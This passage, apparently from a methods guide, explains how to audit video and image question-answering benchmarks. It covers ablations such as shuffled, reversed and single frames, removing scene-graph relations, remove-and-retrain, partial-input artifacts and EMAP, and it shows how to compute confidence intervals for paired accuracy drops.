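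The perfect score is unsurprising because the benchmark's builders generated the questions and answers from the same graphs. In the next row, the system had to predict the full graph, including the actions, instead of being given it. It still had the relations between objects, so the 56-point fall doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

Wu and colleagues say that losing the true relations hurts more than losing the true objects, and they conclude that relations are harder to detect. The table doesn't show this. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points when they replaced the relations and by another 7.5 when they also replaced the objects. More importantly, the table includes only one order of removal. A fair comparison needs a fourth combination:

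| | True relations | Detected relations |
|---|---|---|
| True objects | 44.0% | 38.2% |
| Detected objects | Not in the table | 30.7% |

The missing score could be 42% if the true relations made up for most mistakes in object detection, since "person holding dish" also reveals that there is a dish. Removing the objects first would then lower the score by 2 points, and removing the relations afterwards would lower it by about 11. If the missing score were 33%, the drops would be 11 and about 2. Their claim would hold if the missing score were above 38.2%, because replacing only the objects would then cause a smaller drop than replacing only the relations. An auditor should run all four combinations and report the drop from each removal in both orders.

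The system is also too weak for us to infer much about the benchmark from its drops in accuracy. With no true annotations, it averaged 30.7%, while the version of BERT that had only the questions and options, without the video, averaged 31.5%. Some of the drops came from errors in the detectors and in the program that relied on them, and another system might lose less accuracy from the same change.

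Replacing true relations with poor guesses also measures how much bad relations hurt a system that depends on them, while the auditor wants to know whether a list of objects is enough. To test that, the auditor could write out each graph as text and train two language models on the questions, one given only the objects and the other given the objects and their relations. If the two models scored about the same, knowing the relations would do little to raise a score on the benchmark.

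One reason to remove the relations between objects is to test whether a model can rule out some of STAR's options from the list of objects alone. One of the three distractors for each question comes from a different video. If it mentions an object that never appears in the question's own video, the model can eliminate it without knowing the relations, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

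### Switching off part of the model

A model's builders can remove the part that handles relations, retrain the model and see which questions it answers less accurately. Le, Le and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hierarchical Conditional Relation Networks for Video Question Answering* with HCRN, which later answered 72% of AGQA's yes/no questions correctly without the videos.

HCRN combines information from groups of frames and then from groups of short clips. Without relations, it processes each frame or clip separately before averaging the results. The researchers tested it on TGIF-QA, a set of questions about animated GIFs. Some questions ask which action someone repeats or what happens before or after something else, while others can be answered from a single frame. The ranges in the table come from runs that sampled different numbers of groups.

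| Version of HCRN | Repeated action | Before and after | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75.1% | 81.2% | 55.7% |
| No relations | 65.2–66.2% | 75.1–76.7% | 54.9–56.3% |
| Relations between pairs only | 66.3–67.2% | 76.6–76.7% | 56.5–56.7% |
| Relations, but without the question to guide them | 66.5% | 75.7% | 56.2% |

Removing relations lowered HCRN's score on repeated actions by about nine points but hardly changed its score on the single-frame questions, which serve as a control. If the removal had made HCRN worse in general, both scores should have fallen. The difference is good evidence that HCRN used several frames together for the action questions.

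The ablation is weaker evidence that the relations themselves mattered. HCRN did about as badly when it kept the relations but couldn't use the question to decide which ones were relevant. Allowing relations between pairs barely helped, and most of the gain came with larger groups. The full model may have done better partly because it could combine more of the video at once.

The relations in HCRN also link moments in a video, not objects in a scene, so the result doesn't show whether a model needs information about who is holding what. Without these relations, HCRN still got about two thirds of the repeated-action questions right. It may have recognized many of those actions from the motion within a short clip, which this version could still use.

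## Removing temporal information from video

Switching off HCRN's links between moments required retraining the model. An auditor can instead change the video and leave the model as it is. If a model still answers correctly from a single frame, or from frames in a random order, the question doesn't test whether it can follow events over time.

### Five versions of each video

The auditor runs the same questions with five versions of each video.

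| Version | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| No video (blank frames) | The wording, the options and the answer priors |
| One frame | The text, plus the objects, people and setting in that frame |
| Shuffled frames | The text, plus everything that any frame shows, but not the true order |
| Reversed frames | The same, with the events running backwards |
| Full video | Everything, in the true order |

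Two differences summarize the results:

multi-frame gain = score with the full video − score with one frame

order gain = score with the full video − score with shuffled frames

A multi-frame gain shows that seeing several frames helps, but not why. The model may have followed the order of events, or it may only have needed an object that appears late in the video. Shuffled frames still show that object, so an order gain is better evidence that the order matters.

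Rahman measured both gains on TempCompass, which has 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 short videos. The table shows the scores of Molmo2-4B, a small open model. The one-frame version used the first frame of each video, and the version with reversed frames kept the original answer key.

| Question type | Blank | One frame | Shuffled | Reversed | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the action is | 49.7% | 90.8% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
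| How fast something moves | 40.4% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Which way something moves | 37.6% | 34.9% | 39.1% | 33.7% | 55.2% |
| The order of events | 38.7% | 48.0% | 44.3% | 14.9% | 77.5% |
| How something changes | 38.9% | 36.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 81.9% |
| All questions | 41.2% | 51.4% | 54.5% | 44.2% | 72.8% |

Action questions hardly test temporal understanding. The model answered about half of them correctly with blank frames, where chance is 29%, and 91% with one frame. Models do better on speed questions with several frames, but the order of the frames matters much less. The average gain on speed questions from using several frames was 11 points for both the Molmo2 models and the Qwen3-VL models, another open family. The average gain from frame order was 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 for Qwen3-VL.

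Questions about order and change depend heavily on frame order. When the frames were played backwards, Molmo2-4B scored about 15% on both types of question, far below its score with blank frames. It mostly described the reversed event, which is wrong under the original answer key. This is stronger evidence that the model uses frame order than the drop from shuffling, because its answers changed with the direction of the video.

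*TVBench*, the other benchmark in Rahman's study, has 2,205 questions designed to be hard to answer from a single frame or from shuffled frames. Molmo2-4B scored 66.2% with the full videos, 38.5% with shuffled frames and 35.5% with one frame, compared with 31.5% for chance. Most of the model's advantage over chance therefore depended on having several frames in order.

Results for individual question types can still be misleading when a model scores near chance. On TVBench's object-shuffle questions, where chance is 33.3%, Molmo2-4B scored 37.3% with the full video. Shuffling the frames could hardly lower that score, so a small drop doesn't show that frame order is irrelevant. The model may be unable to answer the questions even with the frames in order.

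An order gain can also overstate how much a model benefits from the correct frame order. On questions about which way an object moves, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% with the full video and 8.3% with shuffled frames, where chance is 25%. Its order gain was almost 30 points, even though its full-video score was only 13 points above chance. Shuffling can mislead the model by suggesting a movement that never happened. The auditor should therefore report the chance level and both scores along with the gain.

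### What one well-chosen frame can do

A random frame is often a poor test of what a single image can reveal, because it may be blurred or miss the important moment. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a stronger test called the atemporal probe. It learns to pick a useful frame without any information about order:

1. A program samples a few frames from the video and shuffles them.
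2. CLIP, the image-text model described earlier, turns each frame into a list of numbers, without any information from the other frames.
3. A small network compares these lists with one another and with the question, then gives each frame a score. It receives no times or positions.
4. The program keeps only the highest-scoring frame and chooses the answer whose text fits it best.

Training changes only the small network that picks the frame. CLIP stays fixed, and nothing after the selection step can combine information from different frames.

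On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model chooses which of five captions fits a short video, the probe scored 93.2% when it could pick from 16 frames. The best video model in the comparison scored 92.1%, and CLIP with an ordinary single frame scored 84.8%. A baseline using an ordinary frame would therefore have made the videos seem much more necessary than they were.

NExT-QA was a harder test, with five-option questions written to test causes and the order of events. The probe scored 49.2%, and the video model HGA scored 49.7%. HGA was 4 points better on questions about time, but the probe was 2 points better on questions about causes. Some questions can be answered from a single frame, such as one that asks how a child moved forward when the frame shows the child on a tricycle.

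A near tie with one video model doesn't prove that a benchmark can be solved without video, because the video model may be weak. Buch and colleagues showed this themselves by splitting each video into parts, using the probe to pick a frame from each, and training another model to combine the frames. Together with the original probe, this model scored 54.3%.

They also used a group of probes to find the NExT-QA questions that one frame couldn't answer, based on how confident the probes were and how much they agreed with one another. On this harder subset, the probe scored 20.2%, about the same as guessing, while HGA scored 44.1%.

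The probe's score is low largely because the questions in the subset were chosen for being difficult for the probes. HGA's score is more informative because HGA wasn't used to choose the questions. It scored less than 6 points lower than on the full benchmark, which suggests that it used information a single frame didn't provide.

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on one random frame per video. It scored 92.1% on MSR-VTT-MC, the same as the best earlier video model in their comparison. A version trained on four frames with information about their order scored 93.7%.

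This result shows that a model could be trained for the task without learning how frames follow one another. It doesn't show that one frame was enough to answer the questions, because the one-frame model still received 12 frames per video when it was tested.

Lei and colleagues then built a task where motion mattered more. The model had to find videos that matched descriptions such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", with the object's name removed. The one-frame model ranked a correct video first for 42.0% of descriptions, and the four-frame version for 77.0%. When the descriptions named the objects, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to less than 8, because a model could narrow down the videos by recognizing the object.

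### Sorting questions by what answers them

An average score can hide which questions need the video. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, developed VBenchComp, a procedure that sorts questions one by one. It runs GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video, with the frames in order, and with the frames shuffled in two different ways. It then applies these rules in order:

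1. If both models are right without the video, the question is answerable from text.
2. If both models are right with the frames in order and after both shuffles, the question needs the video but not its order.
3. If either model is right with the frames in order but wrong after shuffling, the question depends on order.
4. All remaining questions go into a fourth group, which includes those that are too hard for both models or need sound.

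| Benchmark | Answerable from text | Needs video, not order | Depends on order | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| EgoSchema | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| Video-MME | 31.1% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| PerceptionTest | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
| LongVideoBench | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| MLVU | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| LVBench | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

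By this measure, fewer than a quarter of the questions in each of the seven benchmarks depend on order. These figures may be too high, because the rule for classifying a question as order-dependent requires only one of the two models to change from right to wrong, and a model that is guessing can easily do that.

Suppose both models guess afresh each time they see a four-option question. The chance that at least one of them is right with the frames in order and then wrong after both shuffles is 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.75²)², or 26%. If a wrong answer after either shuffle is enough, the chance is 41%. Real models often repeat their answers, which lowers these chances. An auditor can measure how often this happens by running each model on the ordered video three times and applying the same rule. Any apparent dependence on order must then be due to random variation.

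The procedure can also miss questions that depend on order, because it counts a question as order-dependent only if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro can answer it. Almost half of LVBench is in the fourth group, and some of those questions may depend on order but have been too hard for these two models, which are now old.

Small groups of questions also make it hard to compare models. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% overall and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%, but LLaVA-Video led 46.7% to 37.8% on the questions that depend on order. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen2-VL understands time less well. But there are only 45 such questions, so LLaVA-Video answered 21 correctly and Qwen2-VL 17. The same comparison on Video-MME is more convincing, because LLaVA-Video got about 22 more right out of 371.

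### Which frames matter

Some questions depend on a particular moment but not on the order of the frames. For example, a model can read a car's speed from the one frame that shows the dashboard. *TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured how often the choice of frames matters.

An image-text model rated how well each frame matched the question and its correct answer. Eight small vision-language models then answered the question with 32 of the best-matching frames and with 32 of the worst-matching ones. A question counted as sensitive to relevant frames if at least two more models got it right with the best frames than with the worst.

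Relevant frames mattered in this sense for 5.6% of questions in MVBench, which has short clips, and 29.7% in Video-MME, which has longer videos. Ok and Lee's stricter estimate was 5.5% for MVBench and 25.6% for Video-MME. It excluded questions that at least half of the models could answer from gray frames, and included questions where the best-matching frames made the models do worse.

The low figure for MVBench is partly due to the method. MVBench's clips last about 16 seconds on average, and the selection program spreads its choices across the video. For a 16-second clip, both sets of 32 frames contain two from every second. Even the worst-matching frames therefore show the whole event, so this test can't show whether a question about a short clip needs several frames.

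Using the correct answer to choose the frames may also make the effect look larger. If the answer is "a red cup", the program tends to pick frames that show a red cup, which could hint at the right option. When Ok and Lee chose frames using the question alone, the models' average accuracy with the best-matching frames was 2.3 points lower.

Ok and Lee describe sensitivity to frames as necessary but not sufficient for temporal reasoning, and they don't claim to measure temporal reasoning itself. Yet they also say that questions about order or duration may not show this sensitivity, which means it can't be strictly necessary. For example, a model needs to know the order of events to say whether someone sat down before or after drinking, but it may do equally well with either set of frames if both sets include both actions.

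In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of losing temporal order and losing the key moment. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling or a button flashing. In a sample of 300 questions, they marked when each important event began and ended, and 88% of the events lasted a second or less.

One test shuffled the video frames for all 1,000 questions. For the 300 marked questions, a second test deleted the frames that showed the important events. The table gives each model's score before and after each change.

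| Model | Frames shuffled | Key event deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% → 19.4% | 30.7% → 15.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 17.8% → 15.4% | 20.7% → 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% → 19.2% | 25.3% → 14.7% |

Deleting the event lowered scores by 7.7 to 15.0 points, and shuffling lowered them by 2.4 to 7.9. The two tests used different sets of questions, but their starting scores were close enough for a rough comparison.

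The results also differed by question type. On questions about whether a brief event had happened, shuffling made all three models slightly more accurate, while deleting the event cut their scores by more than half. The models needed to see the event but not to know what came before or after it. On counting questions, shuffling cut Gemma's score from 17.2% to 8.1%, probably because a model needs the order to tell repeated actions apart.

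An auditor who deletes an event from a video should also test the model on a separate copy with the same number of frames deleted from elsewhere. Without this comparison, the auditor can't tell how much of a drop in accuracy comes from losing the event and how much comes from having fewer frames or a sudden jump in the action.

Models can answer incorrectly even when they have the frames they need. Liu and colleagues gave open models eight frames per second, and human reviewers judged that these frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the 300 questions. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

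### Where a model gets the order from

Two models can have similar order gains but get the order from different parts of the input. A model can use the sequence in which the frames arrive, or position codes, which are numbers that mark where each piece of the input belongs. Many models also receive a written timestamp before each frame.

In a normal video, all of these agree. Rahman separated the sequence of frames from the position codes, using a reversal method from earlier research:

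1. A program feeds the frames to the model from last to first.
2. In the plain reversed version, the position codes follow the new sequence, so the model receives an ordinary video running backwards.
3. In the conflict version, each frame keeps the position code it had in the original video. The pictures run backwards while the codes run forwards.
4. A script compares each answer with two keys, one for the original event and one for the reversed event.

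If the original video shows a background changing from pink to blue, a model that follows the order of the frames in the conflict version will answer "blue to pink", and one that follows the position codes will answer "pink to blue". A drop in the normal score could mean either that the model described the reversed event or that the conflict confused it, so the second answer key is needed to distinguish these cases.

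Rahman ran the test on TVBench questions whose answers change predictably when the video is reversed. For example, a change from a kitchen to a garden becomes a change from a garden to a kitchen. Chance accuracy is 25% for the movement questions and 50% for the scene-change questions.

| Model and question type | Plain reversal: reversed event | Conflict: reversed event | Conflict: original event |
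|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, movement | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, movement | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B, movement | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B, movement | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, scene change | 78% | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scene change | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2-4B, scene change | 78% | 13% | 88% |
| Molmo2-8B, scene change | 78% | 15% | 85% |

All four models could usually describe an ordinary backwards video. When the position codes did not match the order of the frames, Qwen3-VL mostly kept describing the reversed event, while Molmo2 switched to describing the original one. Only the position codes had changed, so they must have caused Molmo2's switch.

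Molmo2's architecture makes its result less surprising. Information can pass between any two frames in either direction, so apart from the timestamps, the position codes are almost the model's only source of information about frame order. If every frame keeps its original code, Molmo2 receives nearly the same information as in the normal video. Its answers therefore don't show that it detected the backwards motion but didn't use it.

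In Qwen3-VL, each frame can draw only on frames that came earlier in the input, so the sequence itself carries information about order. This can't be the whole explanation, because PerceptionLM, a third family of models, has the same restriction but usually followed the position codes. On TempCompass questions about how something changes, its two models described the original event about 71% of the time and the reversed event about 20%.

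The evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the pictures is also weaker on TempCompass than on TVBench. On the same kind of question, Qwen3-VL-8B described the original event 55% of the time and the reversed event 41% of the time. Many of these questions can be answered from a single frame, which looks the same whether the video plays forward or backward.

Rahman therefore looked separately at questions that each model got right with the full video but wrong with only the first frame. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B favored the reversed event by 24 points (95% confidence interval: 1 to 45). Qwen3-VL-4B favored it by only 1 point, which is consistent with no preference.

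Standard scores don't show this difference between the families. On TempCompass, Molmo2-8B scored 73.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.3%, and both gained 20 to 23 points when given several frames. But on TVBench, Molmo2 scored 64.7% and Qwen3-VL scored 55.8%.

The auditor should compare the conflict version with the plain reversed version, because models do worse on some reversed videos even when nothing conflicts. TempCompass includes 95 reversed clips with their own correct answers. The seven models in Rahman's study scored 19 to 33 points lower on questions about these clips than on the same questions about the originals.

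Most of the models tended to answer as if events had run in their usual direction. For example, when a construction time-lapse ran backwards, models still answered that the building was under construction. For six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers described the original event, compared with about 37% expected from random errors.

Reversing a video can also make a question easier. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 38% of the TVBench movement questions correctly with the normal videos and 79% with the reversed ones. Rahman found that the model relied mostly on the last part of each clip. In many clips, the object moved mainly at the start, and reversing the video put that movement at the end.

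The conflict test requires access to the model's internal position codes, so an auditor can run it only on open models. Its results also reveal more about the model than about the benchmark. But the test still matters for the audit because a mistake in how a script handles position codes can hide an order gain.

### Choices that change the result

When shuffling frames, the auditor has to decide whether timestamps and position codes stay in sequence or move with the frames. The table shows how this choice changes the order gain on TempCompass.

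| How the frames were shuffled | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and position codes stay in sequence | 18.3 points | 16.4 points |
| Timestamps move with the frames | 13.8 points | 9.2 points |
| No timestamps, in either the full or the shuffled version | 15.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Position codes move with the frames | 1.3 points | 11.5 points |

If the timestamps move with the frames during shuffling, the model can use them to work out the original order, and an auditor would underestimate how much the questions depend on order. For Molmo2, moving the position codes with the frames almost cancels the shuffle, so a script that shuffles the frames after assigning the codes could make it look as if order hardly matters in a benchmark. The auditor should keep the timestamps and position codes in sequence while shuffling the frames, or remove the timestamps from both the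 original and shuffled videos.

The choice of frame also affects the single-frame score. The first frame often shows what happened first, which can be the answer to a question about the order of events. On such questions in TempCompass, Molmo2-4B scored higher with the first frame (48.0%) than with all the frames shuffled (44.3%). A higher single-frame score lowers the multi-frame gain and can make it smaller than the order gain.

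The choice of frame can change which questions seem to need video. Across TVBench's five types of question about time, Rahman found 355 questions that Qwen3-VL-4B got right with the full video but wrong with only the first frame. When the model received a middle frame instead, it got 41% of these right. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since two of the five types have only two options. Molmo2-4B had 396 such questions and got 18% of them right with a middle frame.

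Both models improved steadily on these questions as they received more frames. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 61% with two frames, 74% with four and 87% with eight. A steady rise is better evidence that the questions need several frames than a single comparison is. For a single-frame test, the auditor should try at least the first frame, a middle frame and a random one, or train a probe that picks the frame. If the model normally receives timestamps, the single frame should keep its timestamp, because some models handle frames without timestamps poorly.

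The "full video" is also only a sample of frames. On TempCompass, Molmo2 typically received 22 frames per clip and Qwen3-VL received 10, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Sampling more frames can raise the full-video score. On Moment-Video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% with one frame per second and 38.3% with five. The auditor should report the sampling rate and any limit on the number of frames, and use the same frames for the ordered and shuffled versions.

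Shuffling the frames of a very short clip may not change their order. Qwen3-VL received only two frames from some TempCompass clips, and a random shuffle leaves two frames in their original order half the time. The script should check that the order has changed.

One random shuffle is also not enough, because some shuffles disrupt a video more than others. Rahman repeated the main tests with three random seeds, which determine the shuffles. Scores for whole benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 1.2 points, so Rahman treated differences of less than about 2.5 points as possible noise. Scores for smaller groups of questions vary more and need their own statistical tests.

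When an auditor compares two conditions that shuffle frames, both should use the same random order for each video. In Rahman's early runs, each condition had its own shuffle, which reversed the ranking of two conditions for Qwen3-VL-4B on 232 questions about movement. The ranking changed back when both conditions used the same three shuffles.

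## What an ablation result shows and what it does not

A score can fall after an ablation because the model needed what the auditor removed, or because the altered images or videos are unlike anything the model saw in training. The second can happen even if the altered versions still contain the answer. A score that stays the same doesn't prove that the model wasn't using what was removed, because it may have switched to another cue.

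### Lost information or unfamiliar input

An auditor can remove a cue from the test alone and run an existing model, which shows how well that model does without the cue. Alternatively, the auditor can remove it from the training data as well and train a new model, which shows whether the rest of the input is enough.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the two results can differ. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color. They then measured how often a standard image classifier labeled them correctly.

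| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 76.68% |
| Complete | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

Removing nine-tenths of the pixels lowered accuracy by 76 points when the model was not retrained. A new model trained on the remaining tenth reached 63.53%, so about 13 points of the drop reflect lost information. The other 63 came from testing the original model on a kind of picture it had never seen.

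Unfamiliar input can lower a score even when the missing part was useless. Hooker and colleagues also made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped to predict the answer, and removed the useless ones first. The existing model soon became less accurate, but the retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers began removing the useful features.

Gray images, scrambled captions and shuffled videos can all confuse a model in this way. A drop is more informative if the model's new answers fit the altered input, as they often did in the reversal test.

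If the auditor can afford both tests, the results are best read together:

| Existing model without the cue | New model trained without the cue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score falls | The cue held information that the rest of the input can't replace |
| Score falls | Score hardly changes | The rest is enough, but the existing model relied on the cue or was confused by its absence |
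| Score hardly changes | Score hardly changes | Neither model needs the cue |
| Score hardly changes | Score falls | The new model trained poorly, since the existing one shows that the rest is enough |

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every setting because training runs differ by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining predictions, still counts this test among the more defensible ones because it controls for unfamiliar input. But the retrained model isn't the one on the leaderboard, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that findings about it may not hold for the original.

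A retrained model can also learn from the shape of the gap. If an auditor paints over the animal in every photograph with gray, the retrained model may learn to recognize a giraffe by its gray outline, so its score stays high even though the animal is gone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) therefore separates the information in the removed pixels from the information in the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to fill the gap with a noisy blend of nearby pixels so that the outline is harder to detect.

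An easier way to avoid unfamiliar input is to replace the image with a normal one from another question and count how often the model changes its answer. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues did this with VQA 2.0, which pairs questions with similar images that have different answers. BLIP changed its answer in 65.1% of cases when they swapped the image and 89.6% when they swapped the question.

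Elazar and colleagues' figures indicate that the model is influenced more by text than by images, the opposite of what they conclude, because a higher figure means that the swapped part had more influence. Part of the gap between the two figures may also come from answers that should not have changed. When the researchers checked 25 image swaps by hand, the right answer was still "no" in four of them. If that share (16%) is typical, it would account for almost half of the 35% of answers that didn't change.

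Passing this test doesn't prove much about reasoning either. A model that answers "yes" to "Is the man riding the horse?" whenever it detects a man and a horse will change its answer when the new photograph shows neither.

### Why a stable score doesn't clear a cue

Suppose a benchmark asks whether it is raining, and every rainy scene shows both umbrellas and wet streets. A model answers "yes" if it detects either one. The auditor hides the umbrellas, then the streets, then both:

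| | Streets visible | Streets hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas visible | 90% | 90% |
| Umbrellas hidden | 90% | 50% |

Hiding both cues lowers the score to chance, but hiding either one alone does not lower it, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were irrelevant. As with STAR's annotations, the order of removal matters, because the whole drop seems to come from whichever cue the auditor hides second.

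When several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues found this limitation in their own method, so they removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and looked for a sudden drop. In a visual benchmark, the auditor can list the cues that could substitute for one another and remove them together.

A score can also stay the same because the model never used the cue, as may happen when a model scores near chance on questions about order. To check for this, the auditor can include some easy questions that plainly depend on order. If shuffling doesn't lower the model's score on those, its stable score on the benchmark is only weak evidence that the other questions can be answered without knowing the order.

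### When neither the text nor the image gives the answer alone

A text-only probe that scores at chance does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, as Feng and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper on partial-input baselines. The probe can detect patterns in the text, but a shortcut may appear only when a model has the full input.

They demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Every code word appeared equally often with all three labels, but each pair of code words had only one label. A model given both sentences could get every answer right by memorizing nine pairs, while a model given only one sentence could learn nothing from the codes.

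Something similar could happen by accident in a visual benchmark. Suppose a builder takes photographs from two websites. Those from the first site have a white border, and the builder's program calls them "photos" in its questions. Those from the second have no border, and the program calls them "pictures".

The builder uses each question twice. To get the answer "yes", the program shows the original image, so "Is there a dog in this photo?" comes with a dog in a white border. To get the answer "no", it shows an image without a dog from the other website. With 50 questions, half from each site, the 100 items look like this:

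| | Question says "photo" | Question says "picture" |
|---|---|---|
| White border | 25 items, all "yes" | 25 items, all "no" |
| No border | 25 items, all "no" | 25 items, all "yes" |

The word "photo" comes with 25 "yes" answers and 25 "no" answers, so a text-only probe scores 50%. The border comes with the same even split, so an image-only probe also scores 50%. But a model that checks whether the border and the word match scores 100% without looking for a dog. Its vision gap would be 50 points, which would normally suggest that the benchmark tests vision.

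To find this shortcut, the auditor can give a probe only the question and the border of each image. The auditor could also crop the borders from the test images to see which existing models rely on them.

Feng and colleagues used a similar approach on the real SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.10%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of its earlier errors. For example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" contradicted a premise that ended in "camera". Similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

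They call this an artifact because one noun shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. Part of the gain may be legitimate, since the noun reveals something about the scene. Still, the result shows that a model can benefit from a crude pattern across both sentences, which neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only probe is designed to detect. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their text-only probe, which can't detect artifacts that involve the image.

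### Testing whether a model combines image and text

A model can use both the image and the question without combining them. For instance, it might be more likely to answer "yes" when a question begins with "Is there", and more likely still when the photograph is crowded, whatever the question is about. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) introduces a test for this called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection).

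1. The auditor runs the model on every question with every image, including mismatched pairs, and records the score it gives each possible answer.
2. For each question, a script averages these scores over all the images.
3. For each image, it averages the scores over all the questions.
4. It then calculates a new score for each question with its own image:

new score = question's average + image's average − overall average

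5. The answer with the highest new score becomes the model's new answer.

The new scores are the closest approximation of the model, by squared error, in which the question and the image each contribute a fixed amount. If accuracy stays the same, combining the two did not help the model on these questions.

The table shows two made-up models. Each number is a model's score for "yes", and a negative score means "no".

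| | Adding model: score → new score | Matching model: score → new score |
|---|---|---|
| "Photo" question, white border | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 |
| "Photo" question, no border | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 |
| "Picture" question, white border | 1 → 1 | −1 → 0 |
| "Picture" question, no border | −1 → −1 | 1 → 0 |

For the adding model, the average is 2 for the "photo" question, 2 for the white border and 1 overall, so the first new score is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. None of the adding model's scores change. For the matching model, every average is 0, so its accuracy falls from 100% to chance.

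A large drop therefore shows that a model combines the image and the question, but not that it reasons about them. The matching model, for example, combines them only to check a border. With one yes/no feature in the text and one in the image, there are 16 possible rules for a yes/no answer. Hessel and Lee found that adding a text score to an image score can reproduce all of them except "the two match" and "the two differ".

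They first applied EMAP to LXMERT, a 2019 image-text model, on two benchmarks whose builders had balanced the answers:

| Benchmark | LXMERT | LXMERT after EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LXMERT lost 30 points on VQA 2.0 and 19 on GQA, so it did combine images and questions. Its remaining scores were close to those of simple text-only models (44.3% and 41.1%).

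The results were very different on seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On one sentiment task, a model that could combine image and text scored 80.9%, while a model that could only add them scored 76.1%. After EMAP, the better model still scored 80.7%, so its advantage must have come from something other than combining image and text. EMAP made almost no difference on six of the seven tasks.

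Hessel and Lee point out that these results describe particular models and don't show what the tasks require. A better model might gain from combining image and text where theirs didn't. The method also needs a score for every possible answer, which commercial models may not provide, and the number of runs grows with the square of the number of questions. Hessel and Lee used random samples of 500 questions for VQA 2.0 and GQA, which still means 250,000 runs per sample. Many of those runs pair a question with the wrong image, so unfamiliar input can also affect the averages.

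### How to tell a small drop from noise

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about videos, first with the frames in order and then with the frames shuffled. After shuffling, 90 answers that were right become wrong, and 70 that were wrong become right. These 160 changes lower the score by only 2 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. The same method works for one model under two conditions. Each lost answer counts as 1, each gained answer as −1 and each unchanged result as 0. With n questions:

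drop = (lost − gained) / n = (90 − 70) / 1,000 = 2 points

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(160 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 1.26 points

95% interval = 2 ± 1.96 × 1.26 = about −0.5 to 4.5 points

The interval includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. It also includes a drop of 4 points, so the result doesn't show that shuffling is harmless.

The number of changed answers matters as much as the size of the drop. If the model had lost 25 correct answers and gained 5, the score would also have fallen by 2 points, but the interval would run from 0.9 to 3.1. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an auditor publishes only the two scores. If the scores were 60% and 58%, a reader who treated them as separate samples would get an interval of −2.3 to 6.3 in both cases.

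With the same rates of lost and gained answers, a benchmark would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop.

To claim that an ablation has no important effect, the auditor should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter. If the limit is 3 points, the whole interval has to lie between −3 and 3, and the interval in the example doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test to look for changes in language models' behavior. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

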